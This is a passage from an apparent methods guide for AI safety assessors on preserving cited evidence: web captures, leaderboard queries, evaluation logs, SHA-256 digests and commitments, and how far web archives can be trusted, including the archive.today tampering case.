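Zhang tested several low-compute ways to spot unusable responses and three methods that run a trained model on the text. The test sample had 195 usable pages and 99 unusable responses, 31 of which came from made-up addresses.

| Check | Unusable responses caught | Caught among real pages only | Usable pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little visible text | 76% | 81% | 7% |
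| Resembles the site's reply to a made-up address | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| Block detector from a web-crawling toolkit | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Redirect from a specific page to the homepage | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Wording typical of blocks and challenges | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Best combination of cheap checks | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 91% | 87% | 13% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 82% | 82% | 13% |
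| General language model without such training | 57% | 50% | 6% |

The best combination flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the homepage, or is worded similarly enough to the site's reply to a made-up address. Its result of 86% overstates how well it would work for an assessor, who has no reason to cite made-up addresses. On real pages, checking text length alone works about as well. Nine of the combination's 14 misses were pages that lacked their main content but had enough menu text to pass, including sports pages that load their scores by script. An AI leaderboard built the same way would probably pass too.

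Rendering every page in a browser is slow and still misses some content. The median rendered fetch took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a static one. The rendered client failed to get the content of 6.5% of the pages that the static client received properly, often because the site blocked it or the page failed to load. Rendering only the pages that the simple checks flagged, about a fifth of the total, gave usable content for 81.4% of pages, compared with 80.3% when rendering every page.

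The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhang made all the fetches from one location over three days, and sites may block a different network more or less often. A language model labelled the pages and flagged too many as unusable. On the data Zhang reserved for testing, it labelled 25.5% of pages unusable, while a reviewed sample gave 20.0%, with a 95% interval from 13.3% to 27.7%. The reviewer was another language model. A human who labelled 60 of the reviewed pages without seeing its answers agreed with it on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. Discussion settled all ten disagreements in the reviewer's favour, but the reviewer took part, so the initial agreement is the better guide to reliability. Mistakes by the model that judged support for the claims may also explain some of the fall from 21.9% to 5.8%. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because a robot test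 cannot show that a publisher changed a page.

An assessor should therefore check every capture when making it. They also have an advantage over Zhang's detectors, which had to judge a page without knowing what it should contain, because they know which passage they need. The check takes four steps:

1. Open the saved copy with the internet connection off, because a saved page can otherwise load its missing parts from the live site and look complete.
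2. Search for the cited passage. If it is missing, capture the page again with a browser that runs scripts.
3. If it is still missing, save the page by hand from an ordinary browser, and record that the automatic capture failed.
4. Compare the text around the passage, and any notes to a cited table, with the live page.

A copy from a web archive needs the same check. Aturban and colleagues point out that some archives return a success code even when the page they saved was an error message.

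### Leaderboards and databases

Some sources have no fixed text to save. A leaderboard may show different rows depending on the filters a reader sets, and its owner may add results every day. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, has developed a method for citing such data. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) sets out the method in 12 recommendations, which update a list from 2015. ISO 690, the international standard for bibliographic references, recommends following them.

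Under this method, the host of a database keeps old values when it changes them and records the time of each change. When a reader selects some data, the host stores the query (the exact selection) with the time and a permanent identifier. Suppose a model's score is 61 on Monday and the host corrects it to 64 on Tuesday. Anyone who follows the identifier of a query from Monday gets 61, because the host runs the query against the data as it stood then. The host can also offer the result from the current data, so a reader sees both the cited value and the correction.

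To make the two runs match, Rauber and Parsons recommend that the host always return rows in the same order and store a checksum (a type of digest) of the result. They also advise against queries that calculate averages or similarity scores, because different software may produce slightly different numbers. This is a reason to save the individual scores, as well as the ranking, from a leaderboard that ranks models by an average.

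All this depends on the host, and an assessor can't make a leaderboard's owner adopt it. An assessor who finds no such identifier has to save the result, including:

- the query, with every filter and sorting choice, or the full request if a program made it;
- the time, with its time zone;
- the version of the data, and the date of the last update if the site gives one;
- all the returned rows and columns, in a plain format such as CSV, and the number of rows.

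Rauber and Parsons tell hosts not to store exported copies in place of the query method, mainly because they waste space and are awkward to manage. That advice doesn't suit an assessor who cites a few dozen rows from someone else's database. A copy of those rows takes up almost no space and survives if the host deletes the data, which Rauber and Parsons accept that hosts may do.

Recording a version label can't replace saving the rows, because a host may correct values without changing the label, as METR did with Time Horizon 1.1. Rauber and Parsons also advise hosts against identifying data by "major" and "minor" versions, since a change that is trivial for one user can ruin another's result.

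### Evaluation results

An assessor who runs tests, or has access to a developer's test records, can save much better evidence than a published score. For example, Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for each task, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The log identifies the task and the model, and contains the settings and the overall results. It also records the input, the model's output, the target answer and the score for every test item. The assessor should first check the status field, which shows whether the run finished, because Inspect also logs failed runs.

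By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages between the software and the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail, but the user can choose to keep all of them. For most large providers, it also records the provider's own identifiers for requests and responses. An assessor can use an identifier to ask the provider about a particular request, but only while the provider keeps its own records.

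A score also depends on things that may be outside the log. The assessor should record the most specific model identifier available, because a provider can move a short name to a newer model. The assessor should record the task version too, because tasks can also change, as OpenAI expects its mental health test set to do. The assessor should also keep the scoring code, which is easy to forget. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, if a task defines its own way of calculating the overall score, Inspect needs the task's code to recalculate it. For ARC-AGI-3, an auditor with the action counts and the old and new scoring code could recalculate the scores by either method.

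People also correct logs after a run, for example when an automatic grader has made a mistake. Inspect has a function for this that keeps the original score and records who changed it, when, and why if they give a reason. But someone can also edit the log's data and write the file back without using that function, so the assessor should store the original log before anyone corrects it.

Outside assessors rarely see the logs behind a score in a system card. They can usually save only the card and any data or code the developer has released. They should note when they had no access to the logs, so that an auditor does not waste time looking for them.

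### Storage and time

Saving all this takes little space. Suppose that an assessment cites 300 sources, of which 200 are web pages and 100 are PDFs. The WARC file in Webrecorder's example of a manifest is about 11.5 MB, which can serve as a rough size for one captured page. Assume also 2 MB for a screenshot of each page and 5 MB for each PDF:

200 × (11.5 + 2) + 100 × 5 = 3,200 MB

One copy takes 3.2 GB, and three copies in different places take just under 10 GB. If the average web page were five times as large, one copy would still need only about 12 GB. Evaluation logs could easily take up more space than everything else, because a single Inspect log can reach several gigabytes. Ten logs of 2 GB each would add 20 GB.

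At Zhang's median time, a program would need a little over an hour to render the 200 pages one after another. Checking the captures takes longer. A person who spends three minutes per source opening the copy and finding the passage needs 15 hours for 300 sources. The assessor can reduce this time by checking each copy while reading the source for the assessment, when the passage is already on the screen.

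## Content digests and what they prove

An assessor who has stored a capture will later need to show that nobody has altered it. They can do this with a content digest, a short value computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. A second copy held by someone else would also work, but a digest is small enough to print in the assessment itself.

### How SHA-256 works

Most people who need a digest use SHA-256, a hash function specified by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), it accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits, or about 2.3 million terabytes, and always returns 256 bits. The function pads the input and cuts it into blocks of 512 bits. It then starts from a fixed 256-bit value and updates that value with each block in turn. The value after the last block is the digest. NIST's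 *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) replaced the 2012 edition without technical changes, though NIST decided in 2023 to revise the 2015 edition.

People usually write a digest as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), each standing for four bits. Anyone can test their software against published examples, such as those below. Three come from NIST's *NSRL Test Data*, and the one for an empty input comes from the test code of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

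| Input | Length | First 16 of the 64 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 characters | e3b0c44298fc1c14 |
| "abc" | 3 characters | ba7816bf8f01cfea |
| A test string that starts "abcdbcde" | 56 characters | 248d6a61d20638b8 |
| The letter "a" repeated | 1,000,000 characters | cdc76e5c9914fb92 |

The first of these is worth recognising. If it turns up in an evidence record, the capturing program saved an empty file.

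A small change to a text alters its digest as much as a large one does. Replacing 0.37% with 0.50% in the text of the ARC-AGI-3 paper gives a digest as different from the original as a complete rewrite would. An auditor comparing two digests can therefore tell that the texts differ, but not where or by how much.

### Collisions and second preimages

There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. A hash function is secure if nobody can find such files in practice. NIST's *Hash Functions* defines two versions of the problem. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two different inputs with the same digest. In a second-preimage attack, one input is already fixed, and the attacker has to find another with the same digest.

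Suppose that an assessor publishes the digest of a system card, and the developer later wants to pass off a milder card as the original. This calls for a second preimage. Each altered card has one chance in 2^256 of matching, so the developer should expect to try about 2^256 of them. NIST allows for a known attack that is somewhat cheaper against long files, and gives the strength as 256 − L bits, where

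L = log₂(length of the file in bits / 512)

For a PDF of 5 MB, L is about 16, which still leaves roughly 2^240 attempts.

Now suppose the developer prepares two cards with the same digest before sending either one. It could give the assessor the first and later insist that it had sent the second. This needs only a collision, which is much easier to find, because n files form about n²/2 pairs and any pair will do. A match becomes likely at around 2^128 files. That's still infeasible, since a machine that tried a billion billion files a second would need about 11 trillion years. Still, collision resistance is the property to look for whenever the person who made a file may have a reason to cheat.

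SHA-1, an older function, fails this test. NIST puts its collision strength below 80 bits and deprecated it in 2011. Under a policy that NIST (2022) reproduces, US agencies should stop using SHA-1 for timestamps and other purposes that require collision resistance, and may use the family that includes SHA-256 for all purposes. An old list of SHA-1 digests can still be used to find files that a failing disk has damaged.

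### What a match proves

If a file's digest equals the recorded one, the file is for all practical purposes identical to the one the assessor hashed. The match doesn't identify the publisher, because anyone can compute the digest of a forged system card. It doesn't supply a date either, since an assessor can compute a digest today and write last year's date next to it. (Trusted timestamps and transparency logs address that problem.)

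The assessor should publish the digest or deposit it with someone else, because anyone who can replace a PDF in a folder can also replace a digest stored next to it. Polli and Pardue describe the same weakness in *RFC 9530*, a standard for sending digests with web responses. They warn that someone between the server and the reader can replace both the content and its digest, and they recommend adding a signature or a secure connection.

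Nobody can recover a lost file from its digest, either. Suppose the weak record for the o1 system card, described earlier, had included the digest of the September PDF. An auditor could download that PDF from OpenAI's server, compute its digest and confirm within a minute that this was the file the assessor read. If OpenAI had deleted it, the auditor could still show that the December PDF was a different file, which would at least cast doubt on the charge of exaggeration. But they couldn't find out whether the lost file gave the figure as 0.8%.

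A digest without the content is useful only if somebody else still holds the same bytes. A copy in a web archive may not qualify, because archived pages often fail a digest check when the archive replays them.

*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (Brandes, 2026) gives a figure for this gap in a real collection. Brandes built a system that records and classifies changes to entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. One class covers trials whose main outcome measure was changed after data collection for it had finished. Each record contains the change but only a digest of the earlier entry. A reader can check 80 of the 109 published classifications from the package alone. For the other 29, the reader has to obtain the earlier entry elsewhere and can then use the digest to confirm that it is the right one. This is workable for a public register with a version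 history, but many company web pages don't have one.

A mismatch also needs interpretation, because either the file or the digest may be wrong. An example in RFC 9530 prints 23 bytes of compressed data and their supposed digest. Kleidl (2026) computed a different digest from those bytes. The mismatch alone did not show whether the bytes or the printed digest was wrong, but Kleidl also found that the bytes would not decompress. Once the first two bytes were changed, the data decompressed and matched the printed digest. Polli replied that updating the example would be fine but wasn't sure that it counted as an error in the standard. The RFC had been out for two years by then. An assessor can avoid a similar problem by recomputing every digest from the stored files just before publication.

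### Which bytes to hash

An assessor can hash the server's raw response, the text extracted from it, or only the cited passage, and this choice determines which changes the digest can reveal.

| Bytes hashed | Change it catches | False alarm it raises | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response | Any difference in the file the server sent, including charts inside a PDF | A new menu link, or a code that the server generates afresh for each visit | Scores that a script loads from a separate file |
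| Extracted text | A reworded sentence or revised figure anywhere on the page | A new entry in a list of related articles, or an update to the extraction software | A redrawn chart |
| Cited passage | A changed word or number in the passage | A corrected typing error, or different spacing | A changed definition or qualification elsewhere |

In September 2026, ConductAtlas found changes to a list of links and a repeated title on the GPT-5.5 card page. These changes would have altered the first two digests, but not the digest of a passage about API safeguards. METR's correction of its time horizons would have altered all three digests for a claim that quoted the old figure, if that figure was in the page's own HTML.

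The three digests are more useful together. If only the raw response differs, the publisher has probably changed the page's design or code. If the text differs too but the passage doesn't, the auditor should look for changed qualifications near the passage. If the passage differs, the auditor has to read both versions. The passage digest is the easiest to misuse, because it can match even when the paragraph that explains the method has changed. An assessor should also hash that paragraph.

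"Raw response" is inexact because servers often compress a file before sending it. Polli and Pardue point out that one resource can therefore have several valid digests. An earlier standard, RFC 3230, specified a digest of the representation, but many programs instead hashed the content of the message they sent, which may be only part of the representation. Because a digest of the message is sometimes useful too, outsiders could not tell which programs had done this by mistake. RFC 9530 replaced the old field with two new ones, one for each meaning. A draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, addresses the remaining problem that neither field offers a simple digest of the uncompressed file.

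Many download programs decompress a file without notifying the user. The simplest policy is to hash the file as saved, after decompression, and to say so in the record.

None of these digests covers the redirects, the response headers or the time of the request. To cover those, the assessor should also hash the whole WARC or WACZ file. That digest can show that the stored file is intact, but it can't be used to compare two visits to a page, because each capture records its own time and the digests would differ even if the page had not changed.

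### Normalisation rules and their versions

The digest of a text depends on details that readers ignore. Two programs may extract the same sentence from a PDF with different line breaks, or one may store "é" as a single character and the other as an "e" followed by an accent. Normalising the text before hashing removes such differences. It might reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, store accented letters in a standard form, and drop menus and page numbers.

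Every normalisation rule also means that some edits to the text no longer change the digest. A rule that deletes punctuation turns "3.7%" into "37%", so the digest would stay the same if a publisher corrected one to the other. For a cited passage, it is safer to normalise only spaces and character encoding and accept an occasional false alarm.

Structured data needs rules as well. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, store test results for graphics processors in JSON, a common text format for data. They sort the field names alphabetically, leave out optional spaces and write each number as the shortest decimal that gives back the same stored value. Two people who record the same result then produce identical bytes. A score written as 0.50 becomes 0.5. This does not affect calculations, but anyone who needs to know how precisely the publisher stated the score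 must keep the original too.

An auditor who applies different rules will get a different digest from an unchanged source. In one automated check, a mismatch in how spaces were handled caused 34 false reports of stale sources among 781. The record therefore needs the rules, the name and version of the program that applied them, and ideally a copy of the program.

A digest needs to cover the code as well as the written rules, as one of Brandes's errors shows. The published definition of one class of change was correct, but the code did not follow it and missed three cases. Because Brandes's records include a digest of the code, the corrected records have a different identifier from the faulty ones. If the digest had covered only the definition, both sets could have been released under the same identifier.

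An assessor who keeps the raw capture can recover from most of these problems. If the extraction software changes, they can run the new version on the old capture and store a second text digest next to the first.

### Manifests and linked digests

An assessment with 300 sources may have a thousand or more digests, which is too many to print. The assessor can instead list every stored file with its digest in a manifest, like the one inside a WACZ file, and print only the manifest's digest. An auditor uses the printed digest to check the manifest, then uses the manifest to check each file. The auditor should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list, because checking only the listed files won't reveal any that were added.

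Alpay and Başaran extend the idea from files to the numbers in a document. Suppose an assessor runs a model three times, gets scores of 61, 64 and 70, and reports the median. In their scheme, each run has a record whose identifier is its own digest. A fourth record contains the identifiers of the three runs, the word "median" and the result, 64. A fifth contains the number as printed in the text and the identifier of the median's record. A top record, the root, lists the identifiers of the records for all the printed numbers.

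An auditor who has the archive can then do the following, without an internet connection and without trusting whoever made it:

1. Recompute the digest of every record and compare it with the record's identifier.
2. Check that every record to which another one refers is present.
3. Recalculate each result, such as the median, from its inputs.

Alpay and Başaran prove that if anyone alters a single byte of any record, this audit fails unless that person has found a SHA-256 collision. If someone changes the 70 to 60, for example, that run no longer matches its identifier. They can give it a new identifier, but then the median's record refers to a run that no longer exists. Repairing that record changes its own digest, so the record above it must be repaired too, and so on up to the root.

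The argument stops at the root, because nothing in the archive sits above it. If someone alters a run and rebuilds every record from there upwards, the archive will be consistent, with a new root, and will pass all three steps. The lemma therefore protects only auditors who got the original root from outside the archive. Alpay and Başaran accept this, and say that a rebuilt history is visible to anyone who kept the old top-level digest. Dong and Chen (2026) admit a similar weakness in the system they describe in *CrossAudit*. One company's AI model audits research done by another's and leaves its reports in a Git repository, but the person who runs the system can rewrite the repository's history before publishing it.

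The audit also can't detect a score that someone made up before hashing it, so Alpay and Başaran add separate mathematical tests of the processors' output. They also describe a record as "intact as a structure and hollow as evidence" because every digest matches but the processor that produced the result no longer exists. They tried to reproduce the record of one retired processor on another with a different architecture. All 20 measurements of rounding error and all 8 classifications of repeatability were within tolerance, but the 8 speed figures could not be recovered. A web page that nobody saved can't be even partly reproduced this way, because there is no experiment to run again.

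### Corrections and pinned versions

If an assessor corrects a record in place, every citation of its digest breaks. Brandes instead publishes the records in numbered releases and never changes an old one. Two errors have led to new releases so far. In the first, the program treated a snapshot that it had failed to store as a field that the trial's sponsor had deleted, which made nine of the thirteen records in one class false. Citations of those nine records no longer hold. The second was the coding error that missed three cases. Correcting it only added records, so it did not affect existing citations.

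An old identifier still returns the old record, along with a link to the release that replaced it. Brandes's server also sends each record's digest as an entity tag, a label browsers use to check whether a saved copy is current. A reader who has the digest can check with a single request whether the server's copy still matches, but must trust the server to send the correct tag. Downloading the record and hashing it takes slightly longer but doesn't require that trust.

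A digest or version identifier can also be valid but identify the wrong version. In an earlier draft of their paper, Dong and Chen named the Git commit that contained the code and results it described. They kept working, and an outside reviewer noticed that the draft had come to describe work newer than that commit. A reader who followed the identifier would have found an intact repository that did not match the paper.

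Dong and Chen fixed this by marking a release of the repository that contains the final paper's source, the finished PDF, and a separate file with the PDF's SHA-256 digest. The digest is in its own file because adding it to the PDF would change the PDF. They also warn that rebuilding the PDF from its source may produce different bytes, so the digest identifies the file they published, not every correct build.

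An assessor can easily make the same mistake by capturing a company's policy in March, revising the claim in May after reading the live page, and leaving the March digest in the record. To prevent this, they should check the final wording of each claim against the stored copy and compute the manifest last.

Mismatches occur even in honest work. Dong and Chen report a live use in a computational chemistry project, where the first audit took under six minutes and blocked further steps, partly because of mismatched digests in the manifest.

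### Commitments to confidential evidence

Some assessments rest on documents that the assessor is not allowed to publish, such as the unredacted Sabotage Risk Report that Anthropic gave METR. The assessor can still publish a digest, so that an auditor who later gains access to the document can confirm that it is the same one, although a plain digest can reveal the contents.

NIST defines a hash function as preimage resistant if nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a *randomly chosen* digest. This property doesn't protect confidential text that has only a few plausible values. If the text is a risk rating of "low", "medium", "high" or "critical", an outsider can hash all four words and see which one matches the digest. If it is a sentence giving the number of successes in 100 trials, there are 101 possibilities, and a laptop can test them instantly.

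A digest can reveal redacted words even in a long document. If the developer has published a version with a few words blacked out, an outsider can fill the gaps with likely words, hash each result and compare it with the digest. This works best when the digest is of the extracted text, because the exact bytes of the original PDF are much harder to reproduce.

A salted commitment prevents such guessing:

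1. The assessor generates a salt, which is a random value of 256 bits, and uses a new one for each document.
2. They join the salt and the text end to end and publish SHA-256(salt ‖ text).
3. They keep the salt and the text secret.
4. When an auditor is allowed to see the text, the assessor hands over both, and the auditor recomputes the digest.

An outsider who guesses the text correctly still can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. The assessor can't later substitute another text without finding a collision. The published record should state the length of the salt. Otherwise, an assessor who committed to a salt followed by "not safe" could claim that the "not " was the end of a longer salt and that the text was "safe".

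If the salt is lost, no one can check the commitment, so the salt needs a backup as much as the document does. An assessor could also publish commitments to several texts and later open only the most flattering one. Listing exactly one commitment per source in the manifest prevents this.

A commitment cannot hide what is available elsewhere. Dong and Chen planted 43 errors in a set of test files to see how many of them AI auditors would find. They published a digest of the answer key in advance, intending to show that the key was fixed and that the auditors had not seen it. But a configuration mistake had made the key public from the start, and anyone could also have regenerated it from the public program that planted the errors. Salting the digest would not have prevented either problem.

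The digest also covered only the key, not the rules for deciding which findings counted as matches. Dong and Chen expanded those rules after the auditors' reports were in, and one auditor's score rose from 38 to 43 out of 43. They now treat 38 as the score to report.

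## How far archived copies can be trusted

The assessor may have kept the file behind a digest, a public web archive may have saved the page, or the publisher may have put the document in a repository that stores every version. These copies have different owners and fail for different reasons, so a second copy protects against many of the failures that could affect the first.

### Who holds the copy

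| Copy | Who controls it | Who can read it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor's own | The assessor | Anyone the assessor gives it to | The assessor loses, damages or alters it |
| On-demand public archive, such as the Wayback Machine or Perma.cc | The archive's operator | Usually anyone with the link | The archive fails to save the page, displays it wrongly, alters it, moves or closes |
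| Versioned repository, such as GitHub or Zenodo | The host and often the project's owner | Anyone, if the project is public | The owner or host deletes the project or makes it private |

An on-demand archive saves a page when a user submits its address. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, does this through its Wayback Machine and also collects pages on its own. Perma.cc, which the Harvard Law School Library maintains for academic citations, saves only what its users submit.

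The assessor's own copy is often the most complete, because the assessor can compare it with the live page and capture it again if something is missing. But it is weak evidence in a dispute, because the same person made both the copy and the claim. An archive normally has no stake in the claim, but its copy may be worse, and the assessor can't repair it.

Repositories are the easiest to check. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone can download a file from GitHub along with its digest and compare the two. Most public archives don't let readers download their WARC files, so readers see an archived page only through replay software, which rebuilds the page from the saved files. Several of the problems below arise at that step.

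### Finding a copy by date

Most public archives support Memento, a protocol defined in RFC 7089 (2013) for finding archived copies by date. An auditor who wants OpenAI's o1 page as it stood on November 20, 2024 can use it as follows:

1. The auditor's software sends the live URL to a TimeGate, a service that looks up copies by date, and puts the wanted time in a header named Accept-Datetime.
2. The TimeGate redirects the software to the copy closest to that time.
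3. The archive returns the copy with a header named Memento-Datetime, which gives the time of capture.

The auditor can also ask for a TimeMap, which lists all the copies an archive has of one page. Some services combine the lists from many archives.

The copy closest to the retrieval date may be the wrong one. Suppose an archive had copies from November 1 and December 6. The December copy is 16 days from the retrieval date and the November copy is 19, so the TimeGate would return the December copy, even though OpenAI had updated the page the day before that copy was made. It's safer to use the TimeMap to find the copies on either side of the retrieval date and compare the cited passage in both, as Jones and colleagues did with whole pages in their study of drift.

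Robust Links are a convention for writing links that remain usable if either the live page or its archived copy is lost. Each link contains the live URL, the URL of an archived copy and a date, so a reader can choose between the live page and the copy. If the archive closes, the live URL and the date are enough to search for another copy with Memento.

A Wayback Machine address includes the live URL and the capture time, but a Perma.cc link is only a short code. If an assessor records only the Perma.cc link and it fails, an auditor has nothing to search for. In a PDF or a spreadsheet, the assessor can write out the live URL, the archive link and the date.

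### Publishers that block archives

An archive cannot save a page if the publisher blocks the archive's crawler. In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab found 241 news sites in its sample that blocked the Internet Archive. A count in May found more than 340 US local news sites doing so. The two counts used different samples, so they do not show how fast blocking is spreading.

The publishers block the Archive mainly because they worry that AI companies will collect articles from it instead of paying for them or facing the restrictions on the publishers' own sites. The Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, replied that the public will have less access to the historical record if publishers limit libraries. The publishers' worry may be reasonable, but a block also keeps out a reader who wants to check one citation.

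For AI safety assessments, blocking archive crawlers mainly affects claims that rest on journalism, such as reports about a company's conduct. An assessor can't assume that the Wayback Machine will have such an article later, so they should submit it to an archive on the day they read it and keep their own copy whether or not the archive succeeds. They should also open the archived version to check it, because a server can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page from the one readers get.

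### Archives that move or close

*Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (Aturban et al.) tracked 16,627 archived pages in 17 public archives for 14 months, starting in November 2017. Three of the archives moved to new addresses during that time, and a fourth, Perma.cc, changed the form of its addresses in February 2020. None of the four automatically redirected the old addresses to the matching copies, so the researchers had to search for those copies by hand.

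The four archives had held 1,981 of the pages. For 537 of these, the researchers could not find an identical copy at the new location, and for 20 of the 537 they found no copy at all. To be identical, a copy had to have the same capture time, original address and status code, so a difference of one second counted as a failure. In the archive of the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland, 63 of the 114 failures involved capture times less than 11 seconds apart. The figure of 537 therefore overstates how much evidence an auditor would have lost.

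Some of the other failures were worse than a dead link. Library and Archives Canada had a copy of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's homepage from February 8, 2006. After the move, requests for that copy led to one from October 26, about 260 days later, with different content. An auditor who didn't check the date would have compared the claim with the wrong text. From April 2020 the new site displayed only a notice that the archive was unavailable, and still did when Aturban and colleagues wrote their paper.

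The National Library of Ireland's collection moved twice, and by August 2018 an apparent spam site had taken over its first address. Old citations that use that address now point to a domain unrelated to the library.

Perma.cc, a service that promises permanent links, accounted for 18 of the 20 pages that disappeared. People who had cited the short links Perma.cc gives its users were probably unaffected, because the study used long addresses from a Memento search service. The 18 pages may also have been private captures or files embedded in other pages, which Perma.cc stopped offering through Memento.

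### Why an archived page's digest changes

In a 2023 paper, Aturban and colleagues tested whether an archived page produces the same digest when downloaded on different days, as an auditor might expect. They downloaded each of 16,627 archived pages 39 times between November 16, 2017 and January 11, 2019, each time combining the digests of the page and its embedded files into one.

Only 1,920 of the 16,627 pages (11.55%) gave the same digest on every download. The other 14,707 (88.45%) gave at least two different digests, and 2,670 (16.06% of all pages) gave a new one every time. About 40% had already changed by the second download, on November 18.

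The researchers tried to exclude harmless differences. They left out the banners that archives add to pages and, where an archive offered the original HTML, used that instead of the version with rewritten links. The digests still changed for many reasons, most of them unrelated to tampering.

| Cause | Example | Had the stored capture changed? |
|---|---|---|
| A script chooses content at random | A US Fish and Wildlife Service page showed one of three header pictures | No |
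| The archive fills a gap | An image missing on November 17, 2017 was there the next day | Yes, by an addition |
| The archive redirects to another capture | A request for a page from August 2008 returned different content captured in 2009 | Unclear |
| An outside service edits the response | Cloudflare disguised email addresses on Perma.cc pages to prevent spam | No |
| The archive changes its own addresses | archive.today used different domain names in its links | No |
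| The connection fails | Only part of an image arrived from the UK National Archives | No |

Upgrades to replay software can also change how an archived page displays. For years the Internet Archive could not properly display copies of CNN's homepage made after November 1, 2016, although it had saved the files. When it fixed the software, the missing parts appeared, and any digest of the earlier display no longer matched.

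The 88.45% reflects changes in a combined digest, which covered web addresses, status codes and some headers as well as content, so it is not a rate of changed content. For example, the digest changed when Perma.cc switched from http to https, and when an archive substituted an identical image captured on another day. The researchers still found many new values when they looked at digests of the files alone.

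WebCite, an on-demand archive for scholars, had the most pages with a constant digest (587, or 37% of its pages), largely because it saved little or no JavaScript, which also made many pages display badly. At the Internet Archive, 7.6% of pages had a constant digest. An archive that reproduces modern pages well will tend to do badly on this test.

A changed digest of a replayed page is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The digest of the assessor's own WARC or WACZ file doesn't have this problem, because the file doesn't pass through an archive's software. A single file, such as a system card in PDF, is better suited to checking against an archive, because Aturban and colleagues found that individual files often return the same content. Adding "id_" after the timestamp in a Wayback Machine address requests the file without the archive's changes. Some other archives have no such option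 or alter the file anyway.

### Pages assembled from different dates

An archived page shows one date in its banner, but its parts can have been captured on different dates. The Internet Archive's copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide, for instance, consists of an HTML file, 201 images, 19 scripts and 3 style sheets. When a browser requests one of these parts, the archive returns the capture of that part closest in time to the capture of the HTML file. The two captures may be seconds or years apart.

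An archived page can combine parts captured at different times, which is harmless for a logo that never changes but a serious problem for a leaderboard that loads its scores from a separate file. If an archive captured the page in March but the scores only in June, an auditor would see June's scores under a March date. Each part has its own Memento-Datetime header, so the auditor can check the date of the scores file in the browser's network log.

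Archives also add parts to a page after capturing it. The missing image in the table above belonged to a page captured in December 2014. When the researchers' browser requested the image in November 2017, the Internet Archive fetched it from the live web, so the 2014 page now contained an image captured almost three years later. Looking at an archived page can therefore change it, though most readers would prefer this to a gap.

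The security researcher Ada Lerner and colleagues found, as Aturban and colleagues recount, that an archived page can be altered if no archive has captured one of its parts. Whoever controls that part's address can publish a new file there and submit it to the archive, which will then show the new file inside the old page. A company could in principle change a chart on an archived copy of its own website this way. The Internet Archive has since restricted the domains from which a browser may load parts of an archived page. This helps against files that come straight from the live web, but not against a file that the archive itself has captured.

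### Altered copies and the archive.today case

The operator of an archive can change its contents. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up their own archive, "Michael's Evil Wayback", and saved a NASA page in July 2017. In August their copy showed an atmospheric carbon dioxide level of 406.31 parts per million. In October the same copy, with the same capture date, showed 270.31.

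In early 2026 Wikipedia editors found alterations in archive.today, an archive that saves pages on demand and has an anonymous operator. The site is also known as archive.is and by several other names. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio published a post about how it worked and who might run it. Pixel Envy (2026) quotes Patokallio as saying that from about January 11, 2026, archive.today used its visitors' browsers to flood his blog with requests.

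Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, describes how English Wikipedia decided to stop using archive.today. On February 5 an editor pointed out a suspicious script on the page where the site tests whether visitors are human. Two days later editors opened a formal discussion, in which more than 200 took part. On February 18 evidence emerged that someone had altered archived pages, and on February 20 the discussion closed with a decision to stop using the site, remove existing links and eventually blacklist it.

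According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* (2026), the altered pages were copies of a third party's blog post. In those copies, "Jani Patokallio" had replaced the name "Nora", which made it look as if he had written some of the comments. The copies have since reverted to the original name.

Some parts of this story are better established than others:

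- **Documented:** Editors found the altered copies, and one of them says she posted archived links to these in the discussion. The decision and its dates are on record.
- **Alleged:** Patokallio and many editors blame the site's operator for the flood of requests and the alterations, and see revenge for the 2023 post as the motive. Pixel Envy also quotes a report by Ars Technica that someone signing as "Nora" from archive.today sent Patokallio threats.
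- **Unknown:** Nobody outside the site can say how many other pages it has altered, if any.

The decision affected about 695,000 links to archive.today on some 400,000 Wikipedia pages. This is a count of links, not of altered copies. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of these links, or roughly 104,000, have no replacement.

An auditor who has only an archive.today copy can't tell whether it is accurate, though its text may help the auditor find the same document elsewhere. Some readers thought the editors had overreacted. One argued in the comments below Mitchsavl's article that a single case in unusual circumstances did not show a general willingness to tamper. That may be true, and most of the site's copies are probably accurate.

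A second archived copy doesn't always settle what a page looked like. Nelson, a co-author of the studies by Aturban and colleagues, adapts an old saying about clocks: a person with one archive knows what a page looked like, and a person with two is never sure. Two copies that agree are strong evidence if the archives are independent. If they differ, the auditor has to rule out ordinary causes, such as different capture times, before suspecting anyone of tampering.

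### Publishing digests in independent archives

An archive could alter its digests as well as its pages, so *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes that outsiders compute the digests and store them in other archives. It gives the example of the television host Joy-Ann Reid, who claimed in 2018 that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog or with the Internet Archive's copies of them. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages, but no independent record existed to support the denial.

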